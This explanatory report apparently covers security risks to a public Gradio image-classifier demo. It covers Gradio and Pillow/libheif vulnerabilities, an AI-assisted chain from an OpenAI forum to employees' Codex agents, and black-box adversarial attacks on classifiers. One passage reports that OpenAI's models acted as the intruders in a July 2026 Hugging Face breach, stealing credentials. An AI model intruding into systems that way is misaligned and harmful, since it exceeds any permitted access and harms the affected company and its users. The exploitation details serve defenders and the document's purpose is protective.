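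According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-28414*, Python 3.13 stopped treating certain Windows paths as absolute. Gradio's path check relied on the old behaviour, so it began to let those paths through. An owner could therefore have made a safe demo vulnerable just by updating Python. The attack worked without a login, even on demos that required one. Gradio 6.7 fixed the flaw.

The FileExplorer component lets visitors browse a folder the owner has chosen. VulnCheck's *Gradio path traversal via FileExplorer preprocess* traces a flaw in it to how the code joined that folder's path to the one the visitor requested. If the visitor sent an absolute path, Python's joining function discarded the folder's path. Gradio 6.16.0 fixed the flaw, more than two years after the subfolder mistake in version 4.0.

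Three of the flaws involve logins or other Spaces. CVE-2026-27167 was in the imitation Hugging Face login that Gradio provided so that developers could test logins outside Spaces. As Tenable's *Mocked OAuth Login Exposes Server Credentials and Uses Hardcoded Session Secret* explains, the imitation took the owner's token from the server and put it in the visitor's session cookie (a small piece of data stored in the browser). CVE-2026-28415 was much less serious, and vuln.today describes it as a faulty redirect in the login process. CVE-2026-28416 is the flaw that Bitsight matched to thousands of servers. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Gradio* attributes it to the settings of the loaded Space, which could name an internal address for the victim's server to contact. Version 6.6.0 fixed both this flaw and the redirect.

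The newest of the six flaws is also in the file route. VulnCheck's *Gradio open redirect and SSRF via gradio_api file endpoint* reports that the route accepted web addresses without checking them. VulnCheck calls the result client-side SSRF, which suggests that the software calling the demo makes the harmful request, rather than the demo's own server. If so, the main danger is to other services that use the demo automatically.

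Severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws an owner should worry about. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59806* gives that flaw 4.9 (medium) under one version of the scoring system and 7.4 (high) under another. For the stolen-token flaw, Corgea lists scores of 5.9 and 0.0, while Tenable rates it high. Owners will learn more by checking whether their demo has the affected feature. The running example has no login button or file browser and loads no other Spaces. On a Linux server it would avoid the first five flaws in the table, and an upgrade to 6.20.0 would fix the sixth. Many of the flaws from 2023 and 2024 affected ordinary demos, and would have affected this one too.

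### Which flaws attackers have used

Most of these flaws are known only because researchers found them. Gradio's maintainers said they knew of no attacks on users through the file-reading flaw fixed in version 4.19.2. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation of the FileExplorer flaw as of 2 July 2026, according to its assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-49119*. These statements are weak evidence of safety, because a request that reads a file looks much like one that fetches a picture, and few owners of hobby demos study their logs.

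The Windows flaw is the exception. In March 2026, CISA knew only of a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack works. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-28414* now lists it as exploited in real attacks, based on VulnCheck's catalogue, but gives no details of the victims or their losses. Few public demos are likely to run on Windows, so there are probably few possible victims.

Hugging Face was breached in July 2026, but the intrusion did not start in Gradio. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it began with a malicious dataset and reports no evidence of tampering with public Spaces. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the intruder was a group of OpenAI's models, active from 9 to 13 July.

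Even so, the intruder in the attack on Hugging Face, which develops Gradio, used a file-reading flaw to steal credentials, much as Horizon3 had demonstrated on its test Space. A later account by Hugging Face, quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, describes a dataset that made the processing software return the contents of local files. The intruder used it to read a worker machine's environment, including its secrets and tokens. A second flaw then let the intruder run code.

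The best evidence on SSRF comes from MLflow, a free platform for managing machine-learning models. When a model changes, MLflow can notify other services by sending a message to an address the user enters. It also has a route for testing such an address. In versions before 3.15.0, the test required no login and showed the user the response.

MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) describes two flaws in the SSRF check that MLflow's developers added in version 3.10.0. The server checked the address that the user entered but followed redirects without checking where they led. It also looked up the host's name again after the check, so an attacker who controlled the name could point it at a public machine for the check and an internal one for the request. A demo owner who writes a filter for image links could easily make both mistakes. To avoid them, the filter has to examine every redirect, and the server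 has to connect to the same IP address that the filter approved.

Attackers used a flaw in MLflow to reach cloud metadata services and steal credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. The security company WatchTowr saw the first attacks within hours of the flaw getting its CVE number. The public record appeared on 17 August 2026, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities two days later.

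An attacker who scans the internet for SSRF flaws has little reason to care what a server is for, and a Gradio demo on a cloud machine can expose the same kind of credentials as an MLflow server. MLflow may still be the more attractive target, because companies use it to manage models in production and it has more than 60 million downloads a month. The owner of a Gradio demo may have only hours to install a fix, but Horizon3's test Space was still vulnerable more than five months after Gradio released one.

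## Pillow and libheif: attacks through the image file

Even with every Gradio fix installed, a demo still has to open files made by strangers. Python demos usually do this with Pillow, a free image library that is installed with Gradio. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company OX Security that Pillow is downloaded about 436 million times a month. Researchers found dozens of flaws in Pillow in 2026. They also found serious flaws in libheif, a library that opens iPhone photographs and is included in a minority of demos.

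### Why decoding is dangerous

Pillow has more than 40 parsers, each containing the code to read one format, according to *Security*, its page on risks for developers. They cover common formats such as JPEG and PNG, but also Photoshop documents, satellite images and pictures from the earliest versions of Microsoft Paint.

Pillow chooses a parser based on the file's first bytes and ignores the extension. If a file named safe.png is actually a TIFF or EPS file, Pillow runs the parser for that format. Accepting only names ending in .jpg or .png therefore doesn't limit which parsers an upload can trigger.

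Much of this code is in C, including about 87 of Pillow's own source files and the libraries it uses for JPEG, PNG, TIFF and WebP. A C program does not automatically check that it stays inside the memory it has reserved. Suppose a file's header describes a picture 100 pixels wide, and the parser reserves enough memory for rows of that width. If the data that follow produce rows of 200 pixels and the parser doesn't check for this, it writes the second half of each row over whatever comes next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow. Usually the program crashes, but an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully may get it to run commands. In an out-of-bounds read, the program instead reads outside the reserved memory and copies what is there into the picture.

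All of this happens before the classifier runs, so the file doesn't have to show anything, and the classifier's accuracy and resistance to adversarial examples make no difference.

The C libraries are hard to keep up to date. Pillow's ready-made packages contain their own copies, which operating system updates don't change. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Pillow package* includes a 2026 report about OpenJPEG, the library for JPEG 2000 files. OpenJPEG's developers had fixed a buffer overflow in their development code but had never released the fix. Every Pillow package from version 11.1.0 onwards contained the faulty code, and loading an image in the ordinary way could reach it.

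### Pillow 13.0.0

Pillow's maintainers released version 13.0.0 on 16 October 2026 with many security fixes. For an upload site, the most alarming of the fixed flaws involved FlashPix, a 1990s format that stores a photograph as JPEG tiles at several sizes. A crafted tile could overflow the memory Pillow had reserved for it, and whoever reported the flaw showed that a single file could run an attacker's command.

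Opening the file would have been enough to trigger the attack on a vulnerable server, even if the program opened it only to check the image's format or dimensions. Many programs make this check on uploads by opening them, because Pillow normally reads the header when it opens an image and decodes the pixels later.

The attack also works only if olefile, an optional Python package, is installed. FlashPix files use the same container format as old Microsoft Office documents, and Pillow uses olefile to read it. The running example doesn't need olefile, so a container built only for the demo would probably lack it, but a shared university machine where people have installed Python packages for years might well have it. vuln.today's *Python Pillow* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-112398, with a score of 9.2 out of 10.

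The EPS flaw, CVE-2026-112900, works differently. An EPS file is a program in PostScript, a language for describing printed pages, and running the program draws the picture. Pillow can't run PostScript, so it starts a separate program, Ghostscript, and passes it the file's name. Pillow versions 2.6.0 to 12.3.0 did not check that name first, so Ghostscript could read a suitably chosen name as a command-line option instead of a file. The option could then direct Ghostscript to a second file containing the attacker's commands.

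The attack depends on the file name, so the picture can be harmless. It works only if the server has Ghostscript installed and the application passes Pillow a file name that the visitor controls. According to The Hacker News, the realistic targets are therefore upload pages that keep the visitor's file name or build a new one from it. Pillow 13.0.0 turns the name into a full path, which Ghostscript can't mistake for an option. Gradio already opens uploads by their full path in its cache directory, so an ordinary Gradio demo was probably safe.

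Pillow's maintainers rate the EPS flaw moderate, while GitHub, which assigned the CVE record, gives it a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.2. They agree on the facts, including that the attacker must control the file name. The maintainers rate the flaw lower because many applications never meet that condition. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet run commands, with no special conditions, typically scores 9.3, so the condition seems to have lowered the score by only a tenth of a point. The 9.2 is a fair measure of the damage on a server where the condition holds, but a poor guide to how many such servers there are.

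Five days after Pillow's release, Drupal's *Ffmpeg Image Toolkit* (2026) warned of the same mistake in an add-on for Drupal, a system for building websites. The add-on passed file names to ffmpeg, a media converter, without cleaning them properly, which could allow remote code execution by anyone who could upload images.

A trusted file extension does not make a file safe to open in Ghostscript. *How We Hacked the Pipes* (Yibelo, November 2026) described a memory flaw in Ghostscript's font loader that let a crafted document escape the built-in sandbox and run commands. Yibelo's team tricked almost every upload-accepting application it tested into passing Ghostscript a file with a trusted extension. Pillow 13.0.0 presumably does not prevent this, because the danger is in the file's contents.

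The other fixes in version 13.0.0 cover many formats. The table lists five of the flaws and whether each would affect the running example on an older version of Pillow, based on the conditions that GitLab, The Hacker News and vuln.today describe.

| Flaw | File | What the attacker can do | Running example affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-112403 | Lossless JPEG | Crash the server, possibly run code | Only if the site makes thumbnails |
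| CVE-2026-112393 | Compressed TIFF saved to memory | Crash the server, or run code with the help of a second flaw | No, it never saves TIFFs |
| CVE-2026-112399 | Animated PNG | Exhaust the server's memory | Yes |
| CVE-2026-112405 | IPTC | Crash the server | Yes, on version 12 |
| CVE-2026-112897 | TIFF | Read leftover server memory | Yes, because it returns pixels |

The Hacker News knew of no attacks that used any of the flaws fixed in this release.

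### From a forum upload to OpenAI's code

iPhones save photographs as HEIC files, a variety of the HEIF format. Many programs open these files, and files in the related AVIF format, with libheif. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron used a flaw in libheif as the first step of an attack that ended inside OpenAI's private code, as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, recount almost hour by hour.

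OpenAI's help forum runs on Discourse, a widely used forum program. Discourse normally checked uploaded pictures with the FastImage library, which could not read HEIF. It therefore sent HEIF files to ImageMagick, a general-purpose image converter, which used libheif.

On 23 July, the researchers began reviewing how Discourse handles uploads. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, a copy of the Discourse container and asked it to look for security problems in the installed libheif. The model found a buffer overflow that libheif's developers had removed the previous year without recording the change as a security fix. Debian, the Linux distribution that supplied the package, had not carried the change over to its older version of libheif.

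By about 06:00 UTC on 25 July, the researchers could run commands on the forum's server and had administrator access to the forum. To get access to OpenAI's own systems, they needed a separate flaw, a misconfiguration in the company's single sign-on, which lets people log in to other sites with their OpenAI account. Forum members could log in this way, and the flaw let an attacker who controlled the forum take over their ChatGPT accounts.

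The accounts that the researchers took over included those of several OpenAI employees. These accounts also gave access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can connect to services such as GitHub, Slack and email. That afternoon the researchers used one employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request (a proposed code change) in OpenAI's main internal repository. They stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC, less than 72 hours after they found the libheif flaw.

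The researchers had sent OpenAI a first report that morning, and at 22:49 UTC the company confirmed that it had fixed the problem on its side. Discourse received a report the same day, had a fix ready on 27 July and published an advisory on 28 July. It also put its image processing in a sandbox. On 1 September, OpenAI paid them $6,500 for the flaw in its own systems and stressed that its bounty programme excluded testing on the forum.

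Without the sign-on flaw, the attack would probably have ended at the forum, which Discourse hosts on its own servers. The running example has no login, so the same first step would give an attacker a GPU and other visitors' uploads but no accounts. A demo with a Hugging Face login button could expose accounts as well.

An ordinary Python demo, however, does not use libheif. Pillow's security page doesn't list it among the C libraries that Pillow uses, and Pillow opens AVIF files with a different library, libavif. *Pillow 12.1.1 released with fix for CVE-2026-25990* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes release notes that mention a patch to libavif. HEIF support comes from an add-on, pillow-heif or pi-heif, which an owner might install after visitors complain that their iPhone photos won't open. The add-on can also have its own flaws, such as one from 2026 in pi-heif that could copy server memory into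 encoded images, described in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Pi-Heif package*.

A demo can also reach libheif by calling ImageMagick or another converter, as Discourse did. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, a summary of the wider research, lists Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and the web framework Next.js among the affected products and services. Many of their developers probably never chose libheif, because it usually comes with another package. Hacktron recommends libheif 1.23.2 or later.

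### Server memory in the pixels

Another libheif flaw, CVE-2026-47247, lets an attacker read part of the server's memory from an image the site returns. According to the security company Rapid7, two bugs together cause libheif to fill parts of a decoded image with whatever the program had in memory. They affect grid images, which consist of separately stored tiles. If the site converts the upload to a JPEG or PNG and sends it back, the attacker can recover those bytes from the pixel colours. Version 1.22.0 fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 7.5.

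In Pillow's TIFF leak, for example, Pillow reserves memory for a strip of the picture, but the file supplies too little data to fill it. Pillow doesn't clear the rest, so it still holds data from an earlier task, and Pillow treats those bytes as pixels.

In the running example, the leftover data could include another visitor's photograph or, on a demo with secrets, those secrets. Leaked memory can also help an attacker exploit a buffer overflow. Operating systems load programs at random places in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know which addresses to use. The leaked bytes may contain those addresses. Tiron (2026), in *WordPress libheif RCE*, got past this protection this way on WordPress, a program for running websites, and then used an overflow to run commands. The attack was tailored to exact versions of Ubuntu and Debian.

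The running example is a good target for such a leak if its owner has added HEIF support. Its alterations are so small that most of a leaked byte would survive them. Resizing a large picture would spoil much of the data by blending neighbouring pixels, but a small picture is blended less, so resizing is not a reliable defence.

A demo that returns only labels gives away far less. The leaked bytes would still affect the scores, but the attacker would have to work back from three numbers to thousands of pixels. A preview made on the server and shown on the page could expose those bytes again. Withholding pixels doesn't prevent buffer overflows, but it does keep the attacker from learning memory addresses this way.

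### Decompression bombs

An attacker can also bring down a server with a picture that is merely very large. A 13,000 by 13,000 picture has 169 million pixels and takes up 507 MB uncompressed, at three bytes per pixel for red, green and blue. If the picture is all one colour, PNG can compress it about a thousandfold, to roughly half a megabyte. Such a file, known as a decompression bomb, would easily pass a 2 MB upload limit like Ostrichinator's.

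Pillow uses more memory than this because it sets aside four bytes for each RGB pixel. The picture takes up 676 MB, and a program that converts it to a plain array of numbers before shrinking it needs another 507 MB. A server with 4 GB of free memory could hold at most five such pictures in Pillow.

Pillow checks the dimensions in the file's header against a limit called MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS. It issues a warning if a picture exceeds the limit and refuses to open one that exceeds twice the limit. The default limit has long been 89,478,485 pixels, so Pillow refuses pictures above 178,956,970, though it advises developers to check the value in their installed version. The example has 169 million pixels, 1.9 times the limit, so Pillow opens it, and the only consequence is a line in the log unless the owner has changed how the program treats warnings. With the default limit, the largest square picture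 Pillow will open is 13,377 pixels a side.

Several flaws let files bypass the check. The animated PNG in the table is only 126 bytes long but has declared dimensions of 22,000 by 22,000 pixels. Pillow reserved about 1.9 GB for it before comparing its size with the limit. Another flaw let a GIF of about 60 bytes use gigabytes of memory, but only in programs that caught the oversized-frame error and kept using the same image.

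The July release had already fixed similar flaws. Pillow's *12.3.0 (2026-07-01)* (2026) lists missing or faulty limits for PDFs, fonts and the little-used GD format. It also lists excessive memory use with JPEG 2000 files, which an earlier security fix had caused.

Limiting an image's pixel count doesn't limit how long it takes to process. GitLab describes a 512-byte file in XBM, an old format for small black-and-white images, that kept one processor core busy for about six minutes before Pillow rejected it. The cause was a search pattern that took far too long on certain text. The file would never have reached the GPU, but four such uploads would have fully occupied a four-core server.

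### AI in finding, exploiting and fixing these flaws

Turning a memory flaw into a working attack has traditionally taken much skill and patience. Hacktron reports that using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent cut this work to roughly one to three days, from the first probe of a server to running commands on it. The attacks still had to match the exact version of libheif on the target, and some succeeded only after thousands of uploads. Hacktron sells AI-assisted security research and gives no comparable figure for its researchers working without AI. But the dates of the OpenAI attack fit the reported time, as the researchers started on 23 July and controlled the forum two days later.

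They are also experienced specialists, so their results do not show that a beginner could do the same. The attack takes thousands of uploads, so an owner who watches the logs has a chance to notice it.

Defenders use the same kind of tools. Anthropic found the lossless JPEG flaw in Pillow by using Claude to study open-source software, and the security firm Ada Logics confirmed it by hand. The Hacker News describes this as part of an effort that has found hundreds of flaws in open-source libraries. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also given selected companies and researchers access to its Mythos model through the Project Glasswing programme. They use it to scan software and patch bugs before attackers find them, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*.

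Owners who update slowly clearly lose from this, though it is hard to say who gains more overall. When a library's developers publish a fix, they also show attackers where the flaw was, and an AI model can compare an old package with the current code much faster than a person can. The Discourse flaw is an example, as the corrected code had been public since the previous year. If an attack takes three days to build, an owner who updates once a month could be exposed for almost four weeks.

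### Protecting the decoder

An image classifier needs to accept only JPEG and PNG, and perhaps WebP. Pillow's function for opening images accepts a list of permitted formats and tries no others. The maintainers suggested using this list as a stopgap in February 2026, when a flaw in the Photoshop parser became public before the fixed version was ready, as recorded in GCVE's *GHSA-cfh3-3jmp-rvhc* (2026). Allowing only JPEG and PNG would also have blocked the FlashPix, EPS, TIFF, IPTC and XBM flaws, but not the lossless JPEG or the animated PNG.

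Gradio's image component opens the upload before the owner's function runs, so a list of permitted formats inside that function comes too late. The owner can instead accept the upload as a plain file and open it with code that allows only those formats. Visitors with iPhones can still take part if the page converts their photos to JPEG in the browser, although not every browser can read HEIC. The server should still refuse HEIC files, because a script can send them without going through the page.

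An owner should also avoid installing software that only the unwanted formats need. Without Ghostscript, Pillow can't render EPS files, and without olefile it can't read FlashPix. Pillow's documentation warns against relying on removing individual parsers from a running program, because Pillow has no stable way to do this.

Pillow's default pixel limit is far too high for a network that takes 224 by 224 pixel images. A limit of 25 million pixels would leave ample room for a 4,000 by 3,000 phone photograph, which has 12 million, and Pillow would need no more than 100 MB for any image it accepts. The owner also has to treat Pillow's warning as an error, as its developers recommend, or Pillow will accept images of up to 50 million pixels. An operating-system memory limit on each worker process is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on Pillow running its check in time.

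The server should save each upload under a random name instead of the visitor's file name, with an extension it chooses after checking the format. This removes the condition that the EPS flaw needed and protects against similar mistakes in other programs, such as the one in Drupal's add-on. If the page has to display the original name, the server can store it as text and never use it to open a file.

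None of this protects against a flaw in the JPEG parser, which the demo needs. For this reason, Pillow's recommendations list a sandbox first, ahead of format lists and pixel limits. Hacktron expects more memory flaws in HEIF decoders.

Fast patching is the other protection. An owner can subscribe to Pillow's security advisories and install new versions of Pillow and any add-ons within a day or two. If the demo runs in a container, the owner usually has to rebuild the whole container image. When Discourse fixed its flaw, people who ran their own forums could not rely on the update button in the web interface, because it might leave the old libheif in place.

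## Google Cloud Vision: fooling a classifier by repeated queries

An attacker can build an adversarial example using only a demo's responses to queries (black-box access), even if the demo is fully patched. Researchers did this to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, in 2018. Such attacks then took thousands or even millions of queries, but by 2026 the easiest kind often took fewer than fifty.

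### How the skiers became a dog

Google Cloud Vision is a paid service that labels pictures for other programs. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues chose a photograph of skiers. The service's labels for it included "skiing" and "ski", and they picked "dog" as the target class.

The service revealed much less than a network on the researchers' own computer would have. It returned at most ten labels, and the number varied by picture. Each label had a confidence score, but the scores did not add up to 1, and Google published no list of the several thousand possible labels. "Dog" was not among the labels for the skiers, so anyone making small changes to that photograph would have had no "dog" score to track.

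The researchers therefore started from a photograph of a dog and gradually changed it to resemble the skiing photograph. They brought it as close as they could without losing the dog label, then used more queries to raise the dog score so that they could bring it closer still, and repeated these two steps. The final picture looked like the skiers, but the service's top label for it was "Dog", at 91%. No pixel value differed from the skiing photograph by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. According to the paper, this was the first targeted attack on the service.

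The paper doesn't report how many queries the attack on the skiers image took. It gives counts for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network that the researchers ran themselves while limiting the information available to the attack. They tested three settings modelled on commercial services, each with random target classes and a distance limit of 0.05. The last column below shows what the median attack would cost at the 2018 rates of Clarifai, an image-recognition company. Its nudity filter cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500.

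| Setting | What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few queries | All 1,000 scores, but each query costs time or money | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| Partial scores | The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| Labels only | The top class | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

Hiding the scores made the attack more than 200 times as expensive, though it still usually worked.

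### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker without the weights has to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. The obvious way is to raise and lower each of the image's 150,528 numbers in turn and measure how the target class's score changes, which takes 301,056 queries per step.

Ilyas and colleagues instead changed all the numbers at once, at random. The attacker draws a random direction u, which is a list of one random number per pixel value. They add a small multiple σ of it to the picture x, subtract the same multiple from a second copy, and send both. If the score p of the target class is higher for the first copy, the gradient points at least partly along u. The attacker repeats this for n directions and averages them, each weighted by the difference it made:

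ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [ p(x + σuᵢ) − p(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

The attacker then uses ĝ in place of the true gradient in the white-box attack described earlier, and estimates it afresh for every step.

The two-pixel classifier from the earlier example shows how rough the estimate can be. The two pixels have brightness values 0.50 and 0.30, and the picture is labeled goldfish. The attacker wants the label great white shark, which has a score of 0.354. Suppose σ is 0.01 and the attacker draws three directions.

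| Direction | Shark score after adding | Shark score after subtracting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1.1) | 0.3663 | 0.3425 | 0.0238 |
| (−1.2, 0.3) | 0.3766 | 0.3327 | 0.0439 |
| (0.8, −0.5) | 0.3345 | 0.3747 | −0.0402 |

For the first pixel, the weighted sum is 0.0238 × 0.6 − 0.0439 × 1.2 − 0.0402 × 0.8 = −0.0706. Dividing by 2 × 3 × 0.01 gives −1.18. The same calculation for the second pixel gives 0.99. The true gradient of the score is (−1.37, 1.83), so the second value is little more than half what it should be, but the attack uses only the signs, and both are right. After six queries, the attacker knows to make the first pixel darker and the second brighter.

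In the tests on Inception-v3, each step used 50 queries to try 25 directions both ways. Because a picture has 150,528 numbers, 25 directions reveal very little about the gradient. If the gradient's entries were spread like random noise, the estimate would get about 50.4% of the signs right. That would still move about 1,200 more numbers the right way than the wrong way, and the gain adds up over the steps. The median attack used 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

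Later methods that use scores often don't estimate a gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) picked one direction at a time from a fixed set and either added it to the picture or subtracted it, depending on which helped. They wrote the attack in fewer than 20 lines of code and also demonstrated it on Google Cloud Vision. Square Attack (2020) pastes coloured squares at random places and keeps those that move the scores the right way. It is still the standard benchmark for new methods.

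### Walking along the boundary

An attacker who sees only a hard label usually learns nothing from small changes to a picture, because the label stays the same until the picture crosses the boundary between two classes. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack to get round this. Like the attack on Google, it starts with a picture that already has the target label and moves it towards the original.

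In the two-pixel example, the network labels an image shark whenever the second pixel is more than three quarters as bright as the first. The attacker has the goldfish at (0.50, 0.30) and a real shark picture at (0.90, 0.90). They query the point halfway between the two, then repeatedly halve the remaining gap, always keeping one end labelled shark and the other goldfish. Ten queries narrow the gap to a thousandth of its original length. This locates the boundary at about (0.60, 0.45), a straight-line distance of 0.18 from the goldfish.

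That is still three times as far as necessary, since the nearest point labelled shark is at about (0.464, 0.348), only 0.06 away. To get there, the attacker takes a small random step sideways and a smaller one towards the goldfish, then sends a query. If the label is still shark, they keep the new position, which is closer to the original picture; otherwise they go back and try another step.

A two-pixel image allows only two directions along the boundary, but an image of 150,528 numbers allows so many that nearly all random steps are useless. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that early attacks were slow because they used almost no information from earlier queries. Ilyas and colleagues used a different method, which was even slower. To replace the missing score, they added slight random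 noise to a picture 50 times and counted how often the classifier still returned the target label. Each gradient estimate needed 50 such scores, so one step took 2,500 queries, which explains most of the 2.7 million.

Newer attacks choose their steps better. HopSkipJumpAttack, from 2020, tests points around the current position and uses their labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. Xu and colleagues added momentum, so the search keeps some of its earlier direction at each step.

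*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) concentrates on the start of the walk. Its attack first blends the original into the smooth areas of the target-class picture and leaves the edges alone, because networks rely heavily on edges. It closed 60% of the distance between the two pictures in 251 queries on average, while the next fastest method took 845. After 400 queries against ResNet-50, however, the median distance was 48.8, a typical change of about 32 brightness steps in every pixel value, so a person would see at once that someone had tampered with the picture.

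### Why a chosen class costs more

An untargeted attack on the running example succeeds if the classifier puts the picture in any of the 999 wrong classes, while a targeted attack has to reach a specific class chosen in advance, which may be far from the original.

In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to find the region where a classifier gives the target label. They raised some of an ImageNet picture's pixel values and lowered others, all by the same growing amount, and checked whether the label ever became a randomly chosen target. This happened 0.5% of the time when the pattern of increases and decreases came from an unrelated photograph, and 10.1% of the time when it came from a photograph of the target class. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, even an unrelated photograph worked 21.5% of the time.

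The difference between untargeted and targeted attacks is clearest with RayS. In an untargeted test by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*), RayS fooled ResNet-50 on every picture within 5,000 queries at a distance limit of 0.05. When Yuan and colleagues gave RayS random target classes, it failed on all 1,000 pictures, with the same number of queries and a distance limit four times as loose. The second test used a different network, DenseNet-121, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. RayS was designed for untargeted attacks and starts without any picture of the target class.

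The choice of target also affects how often an attack succeeds. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, ran a version of Square Attack on ResNet-50 that was designed only to lower the correct class's score, and it succeeded on 81% of pictures. Targeting a random class reduced this to 53%, even though they counted any wrong label as a success. Targeting whichever wrong class scored highest after a few steps raised it to 94%. So getting a goldfish classified as a similar fish may be easier than running the attack without a target, while getting it classified as a toaster is much harder.

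### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

The recent results below are all for ImageNet, with a limit on how much any single number in the image can change. The medians cover only successful attacks.

| Source | Attacker sees | Goal | Network | Limit | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krone and colleagues | Scores | Any wrong class | Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 99.2% | 66 |
| Krone and colleagues | Scores | Any wrong class | ViT-B/16 | 0.05 | 100% | 79 |
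| Tariolle and Yger | Scores | Any wrong class | ResNet-50 | 0.031 | 98.7% | 366 |
| Liu and colleagues | Hard label | Any wrong class | ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 100% | 39 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Hard label | Random target class | DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | 40.2% | 645 |

The first two rows come from *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026). The attack trains two small models on the answers it has already received, one to propose alterations and the other to predict how well they will work. It updates them 160 times between queries, so most of the computation happens on the attacker's own computer. On Inception-v3, Square Attack had the lower median, at 31 queries, but the new method was better on the hardest pictures. The third row is the standard Square Attack.

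Average query counts are higher than medians because a few pictures need very many queries. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) gives an average of 401 queries and a success rate of 99.8% for Square Attack on ResNet-50 at a limit of 0.05.

In the fourth row, Liu and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of pictures within 50 queries and on 97.5% within 1,000, using only hard labels. This is surprising because researchers usually treat hiding the scores as a serious obstacle. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that attacks take dozens of queries with scores and thousands without them, and Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, say that attacks using labels alone often need up to tens of thousands. Before sending any query, Liu and colleagues look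 at which coarse and fine patterns are strong in the photograph, since networks tend to be sensitive to the same ones, and build the first alteration from those instead of from random noise. They tested 200 pictures, which is enough to establish a difference this large.

They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, eight years after the skiers attack. At a limit of 0.05, they changed the service's answer on all their test pictures, with a median of 21 queries. This attack was untargeted, so the 21-query figure doesn't apply to forcing a chosen wrong answer, such as labelling skiers as a dog.

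Withholding the scores still helps a great deal against attacks that aim for a chosen class. More than half of the attacks in the last row failed, even though the limit of 0.2 allows changes of 51 brightness steps, four times what Ilyas and colleagues allowed. But an attacker can succeed more often by collecting more examples of the target class. Yuan and colleagues raised the success rate from 40.2% to 77.4% by using 30 photographs instead of one. ImageNet's classes are everyday things such as goldfish and toasters, so finding 30 pictures of one takes a few minutes.

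Showing only the hard label would therefore give the owner of the running example some protection, but only against visitors who want the classifier to give a particular wrong answer.

### Resizing and compression

Most of these tests feed images directly into the network, but a real site first decodes, resizes and crops them. An attack that doesn't account for these steps wastes queries.

An attacker might add fine random noise to a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph and upload it to the running example. When the server shrinks the picture, each new pixel combines roughly 170 old ones, so the noise mostly cancels out and becomes about thirteen times weaker. Cropping then removes any changes near the left or right edge.

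File formats cause a similar problem. In their tests on Inception-v3, Ilyas and colleagues used a σ of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving such a test picture as a PNG would round away the change in about 95% of the pixel values. JPEG also discards fine detail that people hardly notice, including many adversarial changes.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter!*, found that putting a single preprocessing step in front of a network made the best label-only attacks up to seven times less effective. The step turns many different uploads into the same picture, so the attack keeps testing differences that never reach the network. They also found that an attacker could work out the server's preprocessing in a few hundred queries, and that an attack designed around it did as well as one on a network without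 preprocessing. An attacker doesn't need those queries in the running example, because PyTorch publishes the preprocessing steps.

Processing an image weakens an attack more when it happens after the attack is finished, for instance when someone perfects a picture on a demo and then posts it on a marketplace that compresses it again. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) altered photographs of cats until a network classified them as dogs, then saved them as JPEGs. They counted a picture as surviving compression if it lost less than 0.05 of its dog score.

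| Attack | Pictures that survived JPEG |
|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' method | 2.0% |
| The same method with wave patterns instead of single pixels | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% |
| ECLIPSE, Panebianco and colleagues' own attack | 18.7% |

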